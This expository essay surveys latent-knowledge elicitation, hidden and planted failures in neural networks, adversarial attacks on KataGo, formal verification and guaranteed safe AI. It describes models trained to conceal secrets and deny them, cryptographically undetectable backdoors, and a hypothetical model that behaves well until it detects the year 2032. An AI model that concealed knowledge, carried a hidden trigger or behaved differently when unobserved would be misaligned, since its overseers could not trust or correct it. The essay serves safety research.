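Many people doubt that such predictors will ever exist. Real networks don't contain neat Bayes nets or simulate atoms one by one, and ARC accepts that its counterexamples may never come up in practice. In *My research methodology*, Christiano replies that powerful networks will probably include steps that resemble logical deduction and updating on evidence, even if the whole network is much messier. A method that fails in the simple case seems unlikely to work in a messier one, because no method he knows of relies on the messiness.

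This is a good reason to want a method to pass the simple tests, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce the bad reporters in the counterexamples.

Another objection is that the task is impossible because any training method will fail under some conditions. In the same essay, Christiano guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding a method for which nobody could tell a plausible story of extreme misalignment. He compared such misalignment to a computer that starts sending a user's keystrokes to a stranger after unzipping a malicious file. This may happen if nobody takes precautions, but careful programming should be able to prevent it whatever the facts about compression turn out to be. By contrast, he doesn't expect engineers to be able to build a bridge that stands up in every possible case.

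One commenter replied that people know how to design a bridge that doesn't fall down, but nobody could yet write down a training method that avoids extreme misalignment. This is also a fair criticism of the analogy with software. A theorem by Friedl and colleagues has since shown that one large family of methods, those that use only behaviour, can't be guaranteed to succeed. The theorem doesn't settle Christiano's guess, because ARC already expected that a solution would have to look inside the network.

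People may also be able to do without latent knowledge. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, agree that choosing plans directly by the images they are forecast to produce would probably require it, but note that predictors have other uses. They treat a language model as a predictor whose "camera" is the process that collects text from the internet. Someone could give the model an observation that a researcher has started a project and ask it to forecast the observation a year later. If the forecast contains a proof or design that people can check, they benefit from it without asking the predictor what it knows.

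This approach is limited because users can specify only observations. They can ask what would happen if the camera showed a diamond, but not what would happen if the diamond were in the vault. Even a web address attached to an article is only an observation, which somebody could have faked. The predictor infers what probably led to the observation, and its explanation may not be the one the user had in mind. If the most likely author of an impressive research paper is a dangerous AI, an accurate predictor will predict what that AI would write. Hubinger and colleagues hope to avoid this by choosing the observations carefully. Their approach can make a predictor useful for many tasks, but it doesn't show whether the diamond is in the vault when the camera can't be trusted.

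### Recovering facts that a model denies

Experiments can't include facts that nobody can check, but researchers can train a model to hide a fact they know and then see whether someone else can recover it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) did this with three kinds of secret in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*.

| Secret | Model | Main training data | What the auditor had to guess |
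|---|---|---|---|
| A word, about which the model gives hints | Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 300 conversations | The word, in one guess |
| An encoded instruction, such as to reply in Polish | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 43,000 examples | The instruction, in five guesses |
| The user's gender, which affects the model's advice | Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 500 examples | Male or female, in one guess |

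Cywiński and colleagues also trained the models not to reveal the secret when asked. For the word and gender models, they mixed in ten times as many unrelated examples, because training on a few narrow ones can leave artificial traces that make a secret too easy to find. To check that the models could use their secrets, they then tested them on tasks that required the hidden fact. The original models performed at or near chance, while the trained models did about as well as a model given the fact in its prompt.

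The auditor was a smaller language model, with 4 or 8 billion parameters. It was told what kind of secret to look for and given the results of one technique at a time. The most effective techniques started the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let it finish the sentence. A related technique had the model write the user's side of the conversation, where its training to keep the secret might not apply. Other techniques examined the inside of the network, for example by converting its intermediate calculations into the words they made most likely. These also consistently helped the auditor, but less than starting the model's reply did.

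The experiment shows that a model can deny a fact and still reveal it when pressed in fairly simple ways. But the secrets were easy to express in human terms, and the models had learned to conceal them through brief additional training. A human simulator could be much harder to question. It works out only what a person would believe, so it has no hidden true answer to reveal. If someone started its answer with "The diamond is really", the most natural completion would restate that belief.

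Researchers can also train models to be honest by showing them honest answers. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) includes a method for producing these, in which a language model reads an instruction that led another model to deceive its user, along with the deceptive reply, and writes a new reply that admits the instruction. It can do this because the instruction shows what the other model was hiding. For the 40 plans that fake the picture of the diamond, people have only the video and a plan they can't understand, so they don't have the information they would need to write honest answers.

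## Failures that exist but cannot be found by search

People couldn't train an honest reporter for the vault because they couldn't recognise its wrong answers. Even testers who could recognise every wrong answer on sight might be unable to find a question that produces one.

If a predictor errs only when 40 bits of the question match a code, testers who know which bits matter can try the codes one by one. They will need about 2³⁹ tries on average, or 550 billion. That takes six days at a million questions a second and 17,000 years at one a second. With an 80-bit code, the search would take 19 million years even at a billion questions a second.

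Choosing the questions cleverly doesn't help. Until the first failure, every answer is the one a flawless predictor would give, so each question rules out only one code. If the predictor's confidence instead fell slightly with each matching bit, and nothing else affected it, testers could find the whole code with about 100 questions. They could start from any question, flip its bits one at a time and note how each flip changed the confidence.

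Testers who can read the weights don't need to search. The unit that detects the code has a positive weight wherever the code has a 1, a negative weight wherever it has a 0, and no weight on the other 60 bits. Testers can therefore read the code from the unit's weights and write down a question the predictor gets wrong.

### Conditions that are easy to check and hard to meet

Reading the weights helps much less if the failing condition involves a one-way function f. Suppose the predictor fails exactly on the questions x for which

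$$f(x) = y,$$

where y is f(r) for some random r that nobody wrote down. The weights must contain f and y, because the network has to check the condition. But finding a failing question means finding an input that f maps to y, which is inverting f. By the definition of a one-way function, no efficient procedure can do this for typical values of y. A failing question certainly exists, though, because r is one.

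In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton makes the same point with hash functions, for which nobody may be able to find an input that gives a long string of zeros. He adds that people who can read the weights may not need such an input. If they can recognise the branch of the network that the condition switches on, and separate it from the useful parts, they can remove it.

His other example is a language model that behaves well unless its input shows that the year is 2032. Testers can change the dates on some newspaper articles, but a capable model might notice that other details don't fit. In 2032, ordinary newspapers will meet the condition, so a failure that testers couldn't trigger may still happen in use. By contrast, an input is very unlikely to meet the one-way condition by chance, and an opponent with no more information than the testers can't construct one that does.

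### Collisions that must exist

Some hidden failures don't need a special condition. For example, a network's first layer might turn each 100-bit question into five numbers between 0 and 1. Dividing each number's range into 2¹⁹ equal intervals splits the possible results into 2⁹⁵ small boxes. There are 2¹⁰⁰ questions, so at least one box contains 32 or more of them, and any two questions in the same box differ by at most 0.000002 in each number. In general, if a layer compresses n-bit questions into m such numbers, at least two questions will be within about 2^(−n/m) of each other in every number.

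If the later layers are smooth, meaning that small changes in their input cause only small changes in their output, the network gives nearly the same probability of "yes" for both questions. If the correct answer is "yes" to one and "no" to the other, the network must give the correct answer a probability of about 50% or less on at least one of them.

This counting argument proves that such pairs exist without identifying any. If the questions are spread evenly over the boxes, random guessing would take about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ questions to find two in the same box. At a billion questions a second, that would take only three days, but the number of questions needed grows very quickly for larger networks.

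Multiplying data by a random matrix is a standard way to compress it to m dimensions. William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss showed in 1984 that this roughly preserves the distances within any set of points chosen before the matrix is drawn, if the set's size is at most exponential in m. The set of all possible inputs can be far larger, so some pairs end up much too close together. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (2025) gives conditions under which no efficient procedure can find a badly distorted pair, even when given the matrix.

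Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend this to deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a random matrix that compresses n inputs into m numbers, and training doesn't change it.
- The remaining layers are smooth in both directions, so they can neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

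Every such network, they conclude, contains pairs of different inputs whose outputs are far closer together than those of any pair an efficient procedure can find. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the gap is at least a factor of

$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\;\beta},$$

where β measures how unevenly the later layers can stretch distances. With n = 10,000, m = 100 and β = 1,000, this is about 10²⁴. The result assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, have no efficient solution in the worst case. Cryptographers rely on the same kind of assumption for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

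The theorem doesn't cover networks whose first layer is trained, and developers usually train that layer. A collision isn't always a failure, either. If both inputs are pictures of the same boot, the network should give them nearly the same output, and the theorem doesn't prove that the hidden pairs deserve different answers. Researchers often make networks smooth so that tiny changes in the input don't change the answer, but the theorem does show that smoothness doesn't protect against the opposite error, in which inputs that deserve different answers get nearly the same output.

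### Superhuman Go programs with a simple weakness

Real networks also have failures that ordinary testing misses but a directed search can find. The clearest case is KataGo, which was the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go when Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They trained an opposing program, the adversary, by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network about any position but couldn't read its weights.

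An untrained adversary would have lost every game and learned little about winning. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained it against earlier versions of KataGo and versions that searched less, then raised the difficulty as it began to win. This gave the search intermediate successes to build on, which a search for the 40-bit code lacks.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a fixed rule and repeated the search. The second adversary induced KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. This "cyclic" attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength. Finding it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary otherwise played so badly that it lost to amateurs. Human experts could learn the attack and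 beat KataGo without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. This seemed to work at first. The May 2023 network beat the original adversary in 94.1% of games even without searching ahead, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website that accompanies the research. But in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries against the improved networks and two other defences. The table gives search as the number of "visits" KataGo makes to possible continuations before each move. About 64 visits are enough for KataGo's December 2023 network to play at a superhuman level.

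| KataGo version or defence | Adversary | Visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 10 million | 72% |
| Retrained, May 2023 | Adapted cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| Retrained, December 2023 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Retrained, December 2023 | New, not cyclic | 512 | 91% |
| Retrained, May 2024 | New cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
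| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth-round cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| Different architecture | Adapted cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

More search often helps the defender. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a cyclic adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 network, but only 27% when the network used 65,536 visits. Another won 81% against a network that had been through nine rounds of defence, but only 4% when that network used 4,096 visits. Retraining made attacks harder but didn't remove the weakness.

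In the nine-round experiment, Tseng and colleagues used 18 times as much computation to find attacks as to defend against them, and each new defender soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it trained on. But the defence didn't carry over well to rings of a different size or shape, though people found all the rings about equally easy to handle.

The different architecture in the last row was a vision transformer. KataGo's developer had suggested that the weakness arose because KataGo's convolutional network builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board more directly, but it had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method instead. A program that learns only by playing against itself may never meet an opponent that sets this trap.

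*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports better results with a mixture of the two architectures. In 720 games from positions that already contained a ring, the mixed network lost 24% to the original adversary, while a purely convolutional one lost 70%. But that adversary was not trained against the mixed network, and the retrained versions of KataGo also did well against it before new adversaries beat them.

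KataGo's developers released support for transformers on 29 July 2026 and added the first transformer networks to the main training run on 25 August. They describe the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones, but that claim is about ordinary play. Testing whether the weakness is gone requires training adversaries against the new networks.

### Training on the failures that people find

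Adding failures to the training data, as KataGo's developer did, is a form of adversarial training. In 2022 Ziegler and colleagues tried it on text. Their classifier was given a story excerpt and a proposed next sentence, and had to reject any sentence in which a character was injured. Contractors wrote examples that fooled it, and a language model paraphrased them. The contractors then used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the injury score. This works because the score shows whether each change moves the text closer to a failure, as it does when flipping the bits of a question one at a time.

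After training on about 18,900 such examples, the classifier was harder to fool:

| Average time to find a failure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

On ordinary story text, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after the training, so random tests wouldn't have revealed the improvement. The miss rate was low partly because the classifier rejected sentences readily, including about a quarter of the harmless ones.

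This was an early experiment with a small model, but it shows that doubling the time needed to find a failure falls far short of a worst-case guarantee. Ten more doublings would raise the time with the tool to about 440 hours, which one determined person could still spend. The contractors were also not the strongest possible attackers, since Ziegler and colleagues found more blatant failures themselves by using the same tool in other ways.

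In 2018 Paul Christiano described the general difficulty by supposing that the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. A year of testing would then uncover the first 23 failures. A million users running the system for a year would encounter the first 43, if they came across failures at the same rate.

### Failures that need intelligence

Christiano nevertheless hoped that people could find the most dangerous failures. He called a failure malign if the network uses its intelligence to do something harmful, and benign if the network is merely incompetent. Gradient descent makes part of a network intelligent only by improving the network's results on the training data. A part that does nothing during training therefore can't become intelligent, so a malign failure must use parts that were active during training, under conditions that make them behave badly.

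Applied to the model that changes its behaviour in 2032, the argument implies that any skill at planning it would use for harm must have developed on ordinary tasks. It must also check the year during training, even if the answer is always "not yet". People might therefore find the problem by studying what the network computes on its training data, without having to produce a convincing newspaper from 2032. (The argument doesn't assume that the network's abilities stop at the training data, as one reader first thought.)

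This would make the search much smaller, but it isn't a guarantee. People would still have to recognise the dangerous computation, and a critic replied that nobody can be sure of seeing every possible failure in a form they understand. Working out the year also helps answer many innocent questions, so the only suspicious part might be a weak connection between the date and the model's plans.

Repairing failures could make the problem harder to see. Christiano warned that if developers repeatedly train away the failures they can understand, they may be left with the ones they can't. He thought developers who are unsure of their methods and find even one potentially catastrophic failure should treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

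The argument also leaves out benign failures, which can do just as much harm. KataGo's weakness is benign in this sense, because the adversary does all the scheming, but KataGo still loses. Reversing a correct answer about a reactor takes no intelligence either. A benign error can also become nearly malign. In Christiano's example, a system predicts people's preferences slightly wrongly, then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. The search favours strategies that exploit the error.

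### Failures from training and failures that someone plants

Ordinary training is very unlikely to build the unit that detects the 40-bit code. As long as the unit's output is 0 on every training question, small changes to its weights don't affect the loss, so gradient descent can't move them towards the code. For the same reason, training won't remove such a unit if somebody has added one, except perhaps through a penalty that gradually shrinks all the weights. Training is more likely to produce failures like KataGo's, where a way of judging positions works in nearly every training game but fails outside them.

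Christiano's argument doesn't protect against planted failures, because whoever plants a failure doesn't need gradient descent to find it. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a network's trainer can hide failures in it that no one else can efficiently detect, even with all the weights. Bogdanov and colleagues showed the same in 2026 for the class of networks described above.

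An opponent who can't find a naturally occurring collision can't use it, and ordinary questions are very unlikely to hit it by chance. But whoever planted a failure can trigger it at will or sell the means to do so. A network's test results and weights cannot, in general, rule out a planted failure, so people who rely on a network that someone else trained need evidence about who trained it and how.

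## Proofs about a single trained network

People can sometimes prove that a particular trained network has no failures within a stated set of inputs, although nobody can rule out hidden failures in every network by inspection. The proof only has to show that no input in the set can push the output past a limit, which doesn't require finding the worst input.

### Following ranges through a network

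A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise, like the unit that detects the 40-bit code. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that each lie between −1 and 1, and two ReLU units:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2), \qquad y = h_1+h_2.$$

Interval bound propagation computes a range for each unit from the ranges of its inputs. Here x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2. The same is true of h₂, so a few additions are enough to guarantee that the output y lies between 0 and 4 for all of the infinitely many allowed inputs.

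The true range is 0 to 2. If both units are on, y = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is on, y is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, which is also at most 2. The interval bound is too high because h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1 and h₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ = −1, but the method treats the two units as if they had separate inputs.

Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 2.5. A bound of 4 doesn't prove this, so the prover splits the range of x₂ in half. For x₂ between 0 and 1, h₁ is at most 2 and h₂ is at most 1, so y is at most 3. The other half gives the same bound. With k equal pieces the bound is 2 + 2/k, so four pieces give the required 2.5.

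Another way to tighten the bound is to use straight lines instead of intervals. For any z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 2)/2. Adding the bounds for the two units gives

$$y \ \le\ \frac{x_1+x_2+2}{2}+\frac{x_1-x_2+2}{2} \ =\ x_1+2 \ \le\ 3$$

without any splitting, because x₂ cancels.

| Method | Cases | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 | 4 |
| Intervals, x₂ split in two | 2 | 3 |
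| Intervals, x₂ split in four | 4 | 2.5 |
| Straight lines | 1 | 3 |
| Each unit either on or off | 4 | 2 (exact) |

A verifier can always find the exact answer eventually by splitting the problem into cases by which units are on or off, since the network is linear within each case. But n units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Practical verifiers therefore use "branch and bound", which first computes a quick bound and then splits only the cases where that bound is too loose.

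### Why exact verification is hard

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues showed that deciding whether a ReLU network can reach a forbidden output is NP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in NP. In 2021 Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired flaws in the proof.

The problem is in NP because, given a list of which units are on, a computer can efficiently check whether a forbidden output is reachable with those units on. It only has to solve a set of linear inequalities.

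One can show that the problem is as hard as anything in NP by turning a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to make them all true at once. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives a version with one input per variable. Units in the first layer turn an input above one half into a signal for "true" and one below one half into a signal for "false". Units in the second layer add up the three signals for each clause and cap the sum at 1, and the output is the total of these capped sums.

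If every input is 0 or 1, the output is the number of true clauses. Rounding fractional inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. With m clauses, the maximum output is therefore m if the puzzle has a solution and at most m − 1 otherwise. A puzzle with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs only 1,201 units, so an efficient exact verifier for all ReLU networks would imply that P = NP.

An input that makes a network violate its specification is a short proof of the violation, but there may be no short proof that no such input exists. Unless NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt, some networks meet their specification but have no polynomial-length proof that they do.

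Wurm shows that the difficulty also depends on the property:

| Question about a ReLU network | Form | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Can it reach a forbidden output? | some input | NP-complete |
| Does raising one input never lower the output? Do two networks always agree? | every input | co-NP-complete |
| Does some trigger, such as a small patch on an image, always force a chosen answer? | some trigger, every input | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
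| Can small errors in the stored weights cause a forbidden output? | some weights, some input | ∃ℝ-complete |

The first two rows are equally hard for an exact verifier, because "every input is fine" is the negation of "some input is bad". The third is a level higher, and a polynomial number of calls to an ordinary verifier can't settle it unless many complexity classes that researchers believe to be different are the same. The result covers triggers made from a finite set of pixel values. Some detectors search over continuous values, and Wurm shows that this can make a clean network appear to have a trigger.

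In the last row, both the weights and the values they multiply are unknown, so the problem involves polynomial equations instead of linear ones. ∃ℝ is the class of problems equivalent to asking whether such equations have a solution in real numbers. Verification becomes this hard even for networks without ReLUs, which are easy to verify when the weights are fixed. Making the permitted errors smaller doesn't help in general. (The proof needs some weights that the network uses in two places, as convolutional networks do. The case of a single faulty weight is open.)

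These results concern the hardest networks, such as those built from logic puzzles. Trained networks may be much easier to verify, so how verifiers perform in practice also matters.

### What verifiers can prove

The neural network verification competition gives each tool a network, a specification and a time limit, and the tool must prove the specification or find a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The main track had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks, up from 16 benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

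The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 of the problems, or 93.8%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on six benchmarks show how much the difficulty varies:

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
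| Large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

How hard a network is to verify depends on its architecture and the set of inputs as well as its size. Some properties of the large image classifier allow changes to only a single pixel, and one benchmark for indoor robots covers camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre. By contrast, a benchmark for control systems requires proofs over every state a small system can be in, and α,β-CROWN solved all 12 of its problems.

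Participants vote on which benchmarks to include, and the sentence classifiers supply about a third of the problems, so the 93.8% is not an estimate for networks in general. Without those classifiers, the share falls to 90.9%.

A verifier is a program and may have bugs. In the competition, a correct result earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, but the organisers usually don't know the right answer unless some tool finds a valid counterexample. One benchmark therefore contains deliberately hidden counterexamples. On that benchmark, α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect result and another tool, NeuralSAT, gave eight.

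Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 properties of the vision transformers, 77 more than the winner. Its method may be better, but it gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. The transformer benchmark is poor at exposing false proofs, according to its designers, because they removed most of the problems with known counterexamples.

A "proved" verdict in the competition is therefore not yet a certificate that others can check. Ladner and colleagues list requiring checkable proofs as a long-term goal. This may become more urgent as verifiers become easier to write. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months using an AI coding assistant, and it came second, solving 3,108 problems. The competition found no incorrect results from Vibecheck, but if it produced proofs that a small, trusted program could check, how it was written would not matter.

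### Certifying by majority vote

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network's structure by changing the predictor. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on every noisy copy and returns the most common answer. The noise in each input value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

Suppose that the most common answer has probability at least p_A under this noise, and that every other answer has probability at most p_B. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that the vote then gives the same answer for every input within a distance of

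$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the curve below it. If p_A = 99%, p_B = 1% and σ = 0.5, then R = 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16.

The proof considers the worst possible network that answers wrongly on 1% of the noisy copies. That network answers wrongly everywhere beyond a flat boundary, because moving the input straight towards such a boundary raises the share of wrong answers fastest. The boundary has to be 2.33 standard deviations away, which is a distance of 1.16, so wrong answers become the majority only after the input has moved that far.

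In a colour image with 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1, an opponent limited to this distance can change one value completely, or every value by 0.003. The second change is smaller than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

This worst-case guarantee covers changes to one input, but it applies to the vote and not to the original network. The exact probabilities are usually unknown, so people estimate them by sampling, and the certificate may occasionally be wrong. If the network gives the same answer on 100,000 noisy copies of the input, one can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 99.993%. With σ = 0.5, that gives a radius of about 1.9, but it requires running the network 100,000 times.

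Voting can even remove a rare flaw. Suppose a question contains the 40-bit code, and a predictor votes over its answers to copies of the question in which each bit has a 10% chance of being flipped. Only 1.5% of the copies still contain the code, so the flaw hardly affects the vote. But flipping bits may also turn the question into a different one. Smoothing works well only if nearby inputs have the same correct answer, which is more plausible for pictures than for coded questions.

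### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

A network's structure can also make a proof shorter. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Jason Gross and colleagues, tests this on small transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a network's algorithm from its weights.

The longest proof runs the model on every input and gives its exact accuracy. A shorter proof uses an explanation of how the model works and assumes the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a verifier program V(θ, E), which takes the weights θ and an explanation E and returns a lower bound on accuracy that is valid even when the explanation is bad, though it will then be weak.

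Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found preliminary evidence that understanding more of the model made proofs shorter. More faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. But very short proofs generally gave looser bounds, because they had to cover many inputs with one crude worst-case assumption.

The main obstacle is that small errors with no apparent structure add up. Suppose an explanation leaves 100 small terms unexplained, and each may change the output by 0.1 in either direction. If their signs are independent and random, the total change will typically be about 1. A worst-case proof has to allow for a change of 10, which may be enough to change every answer. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might use an estimate of the typical total instead, but the result would not be a proof.

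Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the method in 2024 to networks that learn to combine permutations of five objects. A proof based on their explanation took about a third of the time needed to check every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. But these networks have only 14,400 possible inputs, and nobody has yet shown that the approach works for a large language model, which has far too many inputs to list and whose algorithms researchers understand much less well.

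### What should the proof be about?

It is easy to write a formula requiring a network's output to change little when its input changes little:

$$\forall x':\ \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ |f(x')-f(x)|\le\delta.$$

The formula contains only the network f and some numbers. Nobody can write a similar formula for "the answer is true of the world". For a predictor that answers from a camera image whether the diamond is in the vault, the formula would have to define which images come from a vault with a real diamond, but a fake can produce exactly the same image. If the predictor is wrong about one image, proving that its answer is stable only shows that it is wrong about the nearby images too.

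The formula people want can also be harder to check than a less useful one. A bank might require that a credit score not depend on a customer's religion. Checking exact independence is co-NP-complete, but Wurm points out that a trained network will usually fail the check by a tiny, harmless margin. A more useful requirement is that the possible scores for two groups be nearly the same. For every customer in one group, there must then be some customer in the other with a similar score, and existing verifiers can't handle this combination of "every" and "some".

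In 2018 Paul Christiano suggested three ways to use verification without a full specification. He assumed that an overseer, a person or system that judges the answers, could recognise a catastrophic one.

His first suggestion is to train a model of the overseer and use it as the specification. The model can be very slow, because it doesn't have to run once the predictor is in use. Verification would then transfer the slow model's reliability to the fast predictor. But someone still has to show that the slow model judges correctly.

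Second, the overseer might be built up from something simpler. Christiano calls this amplification. For example, a person answers a hard question by dividing it among many assistants who each act like a copy of that person. A trusted model of one person would then give a trusted model of the whole group. Verification could transfer the group's judgement to a faster model, which could become the assistant in the next round. The first model still needs its own guarantee, which Christiano hoped would be easier to get for a weak model, a narrow range of questions or an explicit set of simple reasoning rules.

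The third suggestion builds on interval propagation, which avoids checking every input by allowing imaginary attacks as well as real ones. In the two-unit network, it allows h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 2 together, although no input produces both. If none of these attacks can cause a failure, no real input can. Christiano proposed extending the overseer's judgement to imaginary attacks and training an adversary to search for ones that cause failures. If the adversary found none, that would be statistical evidence of safety rather than an ordinary certificate. The overseer would also need a sensible way to judge situations that can't happen.

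Christiano didn't think any of these was satisfactory alone. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought the problem of specification ruled out verification unless other methods helped. He accepted that verification might transfer guarantees between models in theory, but expected this to require a lot of resources. Most methods assume unlimited, fast access to the specification, but consulting an overseer is slow, and the overseer's judgements must somehow be extended to every possible input.

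Christiano replied that if the specification is only somewhat slower than the model, verification should also become only somewhat slower. Shah worried more about the number of consultations. He expected a worst-case guarantee to need orders of magnitude more of them than training, with the ratio growing as the environment became more complex. Christiano wasn't convinced that this held in general. If avoiding catastrophe is easy, so that some safe model lies close to almost any model, while the task itself needs nearly all of the network's capacity, then verification might add little to the total work.

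The competition offers some evidence on this, though only for properties that already have a formula. One benchmark uses image classifiers trained so that verifiers can certify them. When its designer tested 60,000 properties of these networks, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 5% of them within 1,000 seconds each. Training for verification therefore helps a great deal, but the computation needed still isn't negligible. This training can also reduce accuracy, which suggests that even this simple property isn't as easy to satisfy as Christiano's argument requires.

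### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed to address the problem of specification by modelling the world. Their programme, "guaranteed safe AI", has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves, according to the world model, either that the system meets the specification or that the probability of harm is within some bound.

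Suppose a self-driving car travels at 20 metres per second, takes half a second to react and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 10 + 25 = 35 metres to stop. If it always keeps 40 metres from stationary obstacles, a verifier can prove that it won't hit one. The proof is valid, but it assumes the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared. On ice, the car might brake at only 1 metre per second squared, and would then need 210 metres to stop.

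The model could include ice and require safety on every possible road surface. That would make the guarantee much stronger, but a car that doesn't know whether the road is icy would then have to keep 210 metres clear at all times, which is impossible in a city. A better car would measure the surface, and its proof would depend on a model of the sensor.

Critics such as Andrew Dickson argue that this difficulty rules out guarantees against the dangers that matter most. For instance, a proof that an AI-designed molecule won't harm people would need a far more detailed model of human biology than anyone has, along with data about the people exposed to the molecule. He thinks researchers will at best get guarantees about rough approximations of the physical world over short periods.

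Supporters reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete. It can give ranges instead of exact values, and a system can refuse to act where the model is too uncertain. AI systems may also help write the models and proofs, and a small program can check a proof, so people don't have to trust its author. The verifier may not need to analyse a large network, since it could instead check each plan the network proposes.

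These replies work best for narrow tasks with well-understood physics, such as braking or controlling a chemical plant. They are weaker for a general question-answering system, whose answers can affect the world through anything its readers decide to do. Proof checking also can't detect what the world model leaves out. In the vault example, the model could include a variable for the diamond's position, so "the diamond stays in the vault" could finally be written as a formula. But if a thief steals the diamond by a method that the model doesn't include, the checker will still have accepted the proof.

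## Certifying every network of a given architecture

A certificate for one trained network stops applying as soon as someone retrains it, because the proof depends on the weights. A guarantee for a whole architecture would last longer. It could take the form of any of these claims:

- No setting of the weights gives the network a hidden failure.
- A checker exists that detects a failure in any setting of the weights.
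- Training this architecture doesn't produce failures.

For almost any useful architecture, some parameter settings produce a network with a hidden failure. If none did, there would be no need for a checker or a theory of training.

### Room for a flaw

Suppose some setting of the weights gives a good predictor with output q, its probability of "yes", and that the architecture has a few units to spare. One spare unit can detect the 40-bit code as before, with output t, and two more can change the final output to

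$$\text{ReLU}(q-t)+\text{ReLU}(t-q) = |q-t|,$$

which is q when t = 0 and 1 − q when t = 1. A deep network also needs a unit in each layer in between to carry t forward. Any architecture that can compute the good predictor with this much room left can therefore also compute the flawed one. Since the code can use any 40 of the 100 bits, each good predictor has about 1.5 × 10⁴⁰ flawed versions.

This argument would not apply to an architecture with no spare capacity. But showing that an architecture has none would require proving that no slightly smaller network predicts as well, and complexity theorists have very few lower bounds of that kind.

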